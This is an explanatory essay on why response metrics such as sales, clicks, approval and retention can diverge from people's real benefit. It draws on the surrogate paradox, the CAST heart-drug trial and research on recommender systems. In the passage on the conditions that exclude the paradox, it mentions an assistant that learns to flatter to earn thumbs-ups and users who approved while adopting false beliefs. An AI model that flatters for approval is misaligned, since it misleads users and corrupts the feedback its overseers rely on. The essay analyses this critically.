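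The right bracket is the effect of changing her response. It is zero for sure things and lost causes, whose response doesn't change. For a persuadable it is her gain from responding, W(1, 1) − W(1, 0), which can be negative. For a sleeping dog it is minus her gain from responding, because the action stops her from doing so. Averaged over everyone,

average benefit = direct effect + (share of persuadables × their average gain from responding) − (share of sleeping dogs × their average gain from responding)

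In the example of three groups and a 10-dollar product, the formula gives a total benefit of 67 cents per person for group A's one-dollar coupon, or 670 dollars for the group of 1,000. The 600 sure things each saved a dollar, so the direct effect was 60 cents per person. The persuadables, who made up 1% of the group, gained 7 dollars each, which adds 7 cents per person.

A live test of sales measures uplift, the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs, but not the direct effect or either group's gain from responding. If the direct effect is zero and everyone gains the same amount from responding, benefit equals uplift times that amount, so more response means more benefit as long as the amount is positive. Otherwise, a company also has to check the direct effect and each group's gain. Suppose a notification annoys each recipient by the equivalent of 5 cents and gets 2% of them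 to respond, with no sleeping dogs. The notification does good overall only if the persuadables gain more than $2.50 each on average.

A randomized trial that records benefit gives the total by subtraction. It can't separate the three parts without further assumptions, because nobody knows which responders are persuadables. If there is no direct effect and there are no sleeping dogs, dividing the rise in average benefit by the rise in response gives the persuadables' average gain. For example, if a message raises response by 15 percentage points and average savings by 30 cents, the persuadables save an extra 2 dollars on average.

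### The surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades because researchers often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, when waiting for deaths could take many years. A drug can harm patients on average even when it improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate helps patients on average. In *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) credit the definition of this "surrogate paradox" to Chen and co-authors (2007).

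A message can raise response and lower average benefit, even when responding helps the average user. Suppose an app has 100 users, and responding to an offer benefits 60 of them by 2 units each and harms the other 40 by 1 unit each. If everyone responded, the average gain would be (60 × 2 − 40 × 1) / 100 = 0.8 units. Now suppose the 60 already respond, and a new message gets 20 of the 40 to respond too. Response rises from 60% to 80%, but average benefit falls by 20 × 1 / 100 = 0.2 units. The 0.8 figure is correct as an average over all users, but the message changed the behavior only of users who are harmed by responding.

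Chen and co-authors illustrated the paradox with invented figures for drugs that treat irregular heartbeats. They assumed that the drugs affect survival only through their effect on the heartbeat.

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with an irregular heartbeat | 0% | 98% |
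| Survival with a regular heartbeat | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 points on average. Yet the drug lowers survival by about 5 points. Most of the improvement in heartbeats goes to patients who hardly need it. Of every 100 patients, 70 hardly need a regular heartbeat. The drug corrects the heartbeat of 68 of them, but each one's chance of survival rises by only one point, which adds 0.7 points to overall survival. Among the other 30, the drug disrupts the heartbeat of nearly 6, whom marketers would call sleeping dogs. Each one's chance of survival falls by 98 points, which lowers overall survival by 5.6 points.

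### The heart drug trial

Real drugs of this type also killed patients. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death, and encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, nobody knew whether suppressing them reduced the risk, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989) in the New England Journal of Medicine.

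The drugs increased deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to a summary of the final results in Journal Watch (1991). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

CAST randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs presumably improved the surrogate. The deaths more likely came from something else the drugs did to the heart, which would be a large negative direct effect, than from the pattern in Chen's invented figures. The investigators could not identify the mechanism. A trial that measured only heartbeats would have favored the drugs however many patients it enrolled.

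*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's later use, argues that doctors then overgeneralized from CAST by extending its warning to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. The trial's patients had survived a heart attack within the previous two years and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The relationship between a surrogate and benefit can differ between groups, so a finding that a surrogate is misleading or reliable in one group may not apply to another.

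### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, list three conditions, taken from work by Parast, Cai and Tian, that together exclude the paradox. For a yes-or-no response they amount to the following:

| Condition | For a product | For an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Responders are at least as well off as non-responders | Buyers do at least as well as people who don't buy | Users who give a thumbs-up were helped at least as much as users who don't |
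| The action does not lower response | The message does not reduce sales | The new version gets at least as many thumbs-ups |
| People with the same response are at least as well off with the action as without it | Buyers who saw the message do at least as well as buyers who didn't, and so do non-buyers | A thumbs-up for the new version reflects at least as much help as one for the old version, and so does the lack of one |

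The condition in the last row is a like-for-like comparison. The original conditions concern the chance of exceeding any given level of well-being, but averages are enough to show why they work. Let p1 and p0 be the response rates with and without the action, r1 and r0 the average well-being of responders, and n1 and n0 that of non-responders. Then

p1 × r1 + (1 − p1) × n1 ≥ p1 × r0 + (1 − p1) × n0 ≥ p0 × r0 + (1 − p0) × n0

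The expression on the left is average well-being with the action, and the one on the right is average well-being without it. The like-for-like condition gives the first inequality, and the other two conditions give the second.

The rise in response is the easiest condition to check, since a live test measures it. With star ratings, the share of ratings at or above each number of stars must not fall, so a higher average isn't enough. An update that turns many fours into fives and a few threes into ones can raise the average but doesn't meet the condition.

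Approval may not satisfy the condition about responders. In the study of Claude conversations, approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

The 100-user app violates the like-for-like condition. Without the message, responders gain 2 units on average. With it, 20 of the 80 responders lose, so the average drops to 1.25. An assistant that learns to flatter has the same problem. Some of its new thumbs-ups are for flattery, so a thumbs-up indicates less help than before. In the mathematics experiment, a practice score earned with GPT Base must likewise have reflected less learning than the same score earned with books and notes.

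An action can also fail the like-for-like condition and still be good for people. If existing responders gain two units each and a reminder brings in people who gain one, the average gain per responder falls, but nobody has lost anything. Failing the conditions therefore doesn't prove harm, though it is a reason to measure benefit. Checking the like-for-like condition also requires data on well-being with and without the action, and anyone who has those data can calculate the benefit by subtraction. The conditions are mainly useful for judging a new action by how closely it resembles actions whose benefits someone has already measured.

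Yin and colleagues wanted a test that works before anyone has measured the new action's benefit. They consider a yes-or-no outcome, such as survival, and assume the action affects it only through the response. With the action, the share of people who do well is at least the share who would do well if everyone responded, minus the share who don't respond. Without the action, the share who do well is at most the share who would do well if nobody responded, plus the share who respond and do well. So the action must help if the average effect of responding is larger than the sum of the share who don't respond with the action and the share who respond and do well without it.

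This test is hard to pass. In Chen's drug example, a regular heartbeat would need an effect of more than 37 points (7 + 30), but its effect is only 30. If a message raises response from 5% to 20%, 80% of people still don't respond, so responding would have to raise the share who do well by more than 80 points, which few products could do. But Yin and colleagues also prove that when their condition fails, the same data could have come from a harmful action. So response data and a positive average effect can rarely rule out the paradox without further assumptions about whom the action influences.

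An action that helps on average can still harm many people. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct an example in which the treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse, a better surrogate harms nobody, and the average outcome improves by 3 points, but the treatment harms 23.5% of people through its direct effect on the outcome. They prove that when the surrogate is yes-or-no and the treatment has no direct effect, the share of people harmed can't exceed the share of sleeping dogs plus the share whom responding would harm.

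Even a randomized trial can't show exactly how many people an action harmed. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore score a surrogate by the worst case among the patterns of individual effects that they consider compatible with the data. The score shrinks toward zero if the surrogate might point in the wrong direction, which in effect means that researchers should ignore it.

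### How much do persuadables gain?

If an action has little direct effect and there are few sleeping dogs, its benefit depends mainly on how much the persuadables gain, which can be more or less than the average person would.

Suppose a product sells for $10, and its value to different people is spread evenly from $0 to $20. People buy it if they think it is worth more than they have to pay. A seller could offer a $1 coupon. The seller could instead run a false advertisement that makes people overestimate the product's value by $5. Or, if people had been underestimating its value by $5 because they didn't know what it could do, the seller could run a true advertisement.

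| Action | True value to the extra buyers | Uplift | Average gain per extra buyer | Average gain if everyone bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon | 9 to 10 dollars | 5 points | +0.50 dollars | +1 dollar |
| False advertisement | 5 to 10 dollars | 25 points | −2.50 dollars | 0 |
| True advertisement | 10 to 15 dollars | 25 points | +2.50 dollars | 0 |

The people who buy because of the coupon were almost indifferent to buying, so they gain little. The sure things, who pay 9 dollars for something worth 15 to them on average, gain 6 dollars each. A company that assumed its new customers gained as much as its old ones would overestimate their gain by a factor of 12. Most of the coupon's benefit comes from its direct effect, since half the population saves a dollar, which averages 50 cents per person, compared with 2.5 cents from the persuadables.

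The two advertisements have the same uplift but opposite effects on the people they persuade. People who respond to accurate information may even gain more than existing customers do, if those who need a product most are the least likely to know about it. This could happen with an aid program if the poorest eligible people assume they don't qualify.

### Temptation

People can also know exactly what they are getting and still choose something they would rather not have chosen. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model this for services that recommend videos or films. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

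choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and a low value means choices depend mostly on temptation. People can also choose something outside the service, such as sleep or another app. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, because Anwar and colleagues assume people reflect more when rating something than when choosing it.

In this invented example, λ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings:

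| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prank videos | 0 | 9 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| Outside option: scrolling another app | 1 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Outside option: studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 3 | – |

A service that follows clicks recommends the prank videos, and the user gets an enrichment of 0. A service that follows ratings recommends the documentary, but a user who would otherwise be scrolling ignores it, keeps scrolling, and gets 1. The best recommendation for her is the science show, which tempts her away from scrolling and gives her 5. If the service also shows her the prank videos, she picks those instead, so an extra recommendation can do harm. Anwar and colleagues point out that this harm has no limit in their model. If she would otherwise be studying, the best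 thing the service can do is recommend nothing, because she would choose even the documentary over studying.

One of the three researchers once rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a service with full knowledge of its users, except for which outside option is available at the moment, should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round. If the outside options' enrichment is independent of their choice scores, the expected enrichment from recommending an item is

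E + P × (u − E)

where P is the chance that the user picks the item, u is its enrichment and E is the average enrichment of the outside options. This is the formula for benefit in another form. Without a recommendation everyone takes the outside option, so P is the share of persuadables, u − E is their average gain, and there are no sleeping dogs and no direct effect.

In simulations with 1,000 users, this rule beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation alone or enrichment alone. When the service's items were more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks worked better than recommending by ratings because it kept people away from those alternatives. The rule also did best in a test based on real film ratings from MovieLens. That dataset doesn't record which recommendations users saw, so the researchers simulated the clicks, assumed that ratings measure only enrichment,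 and tested the rule in a simulation built on their own model. The test shows that the method can run on realistic data, but not that it would make viewers better off.

To use the rule, a service also has to know how good its users' alternatives are, and Anwar and colleagues suggest using brief surveys to find out. Their assumption about ratings is plausible when people rate a film they have finished, but less plausible when they rate advice that flatters them.

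*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a similar idea to restaurants and other outings, where a user who follows a bad recommendation loses travel time. One of its rules, tested on simulated travelers, recommends an outing only if the user has a high enough chance of gaining from it after accounting for travel, and otherwise recommends something safer or nothing at all. A rule based only on the chance of gaining ignores the size of the loss, so it could approve an outing with a 90% chance of a small gain and a 10% chance of a large loss. The paper's alternative rule accounts for the size of the difference between the outing and the best activity available.

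### What personalized rankings are worth to shoppers

An online shop decides which products customers see first, so it could push the most profitable ones. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied an experiment in which the furniture retailer Wayfair showed some customers a personalized ranking and all the others a single list of bestsellers. Personalization led customers to look at more products and buy more.

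The researchers then estimated how customers search and choose, and inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings. The retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit, but the personalized rankings still substantially raised consumer surplus, the value of purchases to customers beyond what they pay. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may have good commercial reasons to serve customers well, because satisfied customers come back.

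This is some of the best evidence that a system can raise response and benefit together in ordinary commerce. A ranking that puts suitable sofas first gives people useful information about what is available. It can also help sure things find a better sofa than the one they would have bought anyway, a benefit that would not show up in sales figures.

The estimate of a sofa's value is based on what customers choose, so an impulse purchase would count as a gain even if the buyer regretted it a week later. Temptation is probably a smaller problem for sofas than for videos, since few people buy a sofa on impulse. The result also comes from a single retailer, and a retailer that gave more weight to profit could leave its customers worse off.

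### Choosing surrogates from past experiments

Technology companies face the same problem as medical researchers. They test many small changes and can't wait a year to see whether each one keeps customers, so they look for a short-term measure, or proxy, that predicts the long-term measure, which they often call the "north star".

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, describe a way to do this at Google. They look at past experiments that recorded both measures and define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the north star:

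quality = alignment / √(1 + noise / variation)

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the two measures. Noise is the variance of the random error in the measured effect on the proxy, and variation is the variance of the true effect on the proxy across experiments.

The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose proxy A has an alignment of 0.9 and noise 8 times its variation, which gives a quality of 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. Proxy B has an alignment of 0.5 and noise 0.56 times its variation, which gives a quality of 0.4. In a test with 16 times as many users, the noise falls to a sixteenth, and quality rises to 0.73 for A and 0.49 for B. A company that runs small tests therefore has a reason to prefer a less noisy proxy even if it is less aligned, just as an analyst with a small trial of student aid reminders might train a model on early filing.

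Tripuraneni and colleagues tried the method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system, combining several proxies into one. They assumed that a new experiment resembles the old ones and found no significant evidence against this in their data. The assumption would be harder to defend if the old experiments changed page layouts and the new one changed how an assistant talks to people.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) explains how the surrogate paradox could arise at a streaming service. Suppose a change adds an hour a week to the viewing of the 80% of subscribers who are least likely to cancel. It also makes the other 20% watch half an hour less and become 2 percentage points more likely to cancel. Average viewing rises by 0.7 hours a week, but the cancellation rate also rises, by 0.4 percentage points.

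Comparing heavy viewers with light ones also exaggerates what extra viewing does for retention, because people with plenty of free time both watch more and cancel less. Bibaut and colleagues instead use past experiments to examine whether changes that increased viewing also increased retention. Each experiment assigned users at random, so free time shouldn't systematically distort the comparison. In a small experiment, however, one group can by chance include more people with free time, which raises both its viewing and its retention. To remove this bias, the researchers split each group, measure viewing in one part and compare it with retention in the other.

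The method still assumes, roughly, that extra viewing affects retention equally for every user. In the 100-user app, the message worked on exactly the people for whom this kind of assumption fails.

### Retention is also a response

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate that Netflix viewers would watch 4% less if the company went back to the type of recommender it used ten years earlier, and 12% less if it recommended whatever was most popular. They also compared how likely users are to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them with how likely average users are to watch it without a recommendation. A response model would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the recommendation. About 51% of it arose because the chosen users were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% arose because recommendations influence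 well-chosen users more, and 7% was the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

These are careful estimates of uplift in viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues treat viewing and the variety of what people watch as proxies for retention and for value to the company, and decline to make precise claims about value to users. They expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to users, but note that this depends on why people stay.

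If people know what they are paying for and can easily leave, their staying is decent evidence of benefit, judged by what they choose. But the subscribers a change retains are persuadables whether they stayed because the service improved or because the company made canceling harder. Even a proxy that predicted retention perfectly would rise in both cases. If a company's past experiments included several obstructive cancellation pages, the method would favor proxies that rise when people give up trying to leave.

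The mathematics does not require the main metric to be retention. In each experiment, a company could record users' later judgments of the service, or what they had learned from it, and then look for proxies that predict those results. It would need many experiments, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.06 with 307 experiments but about 0.18 with 30, even before counting the noise in people's answers.
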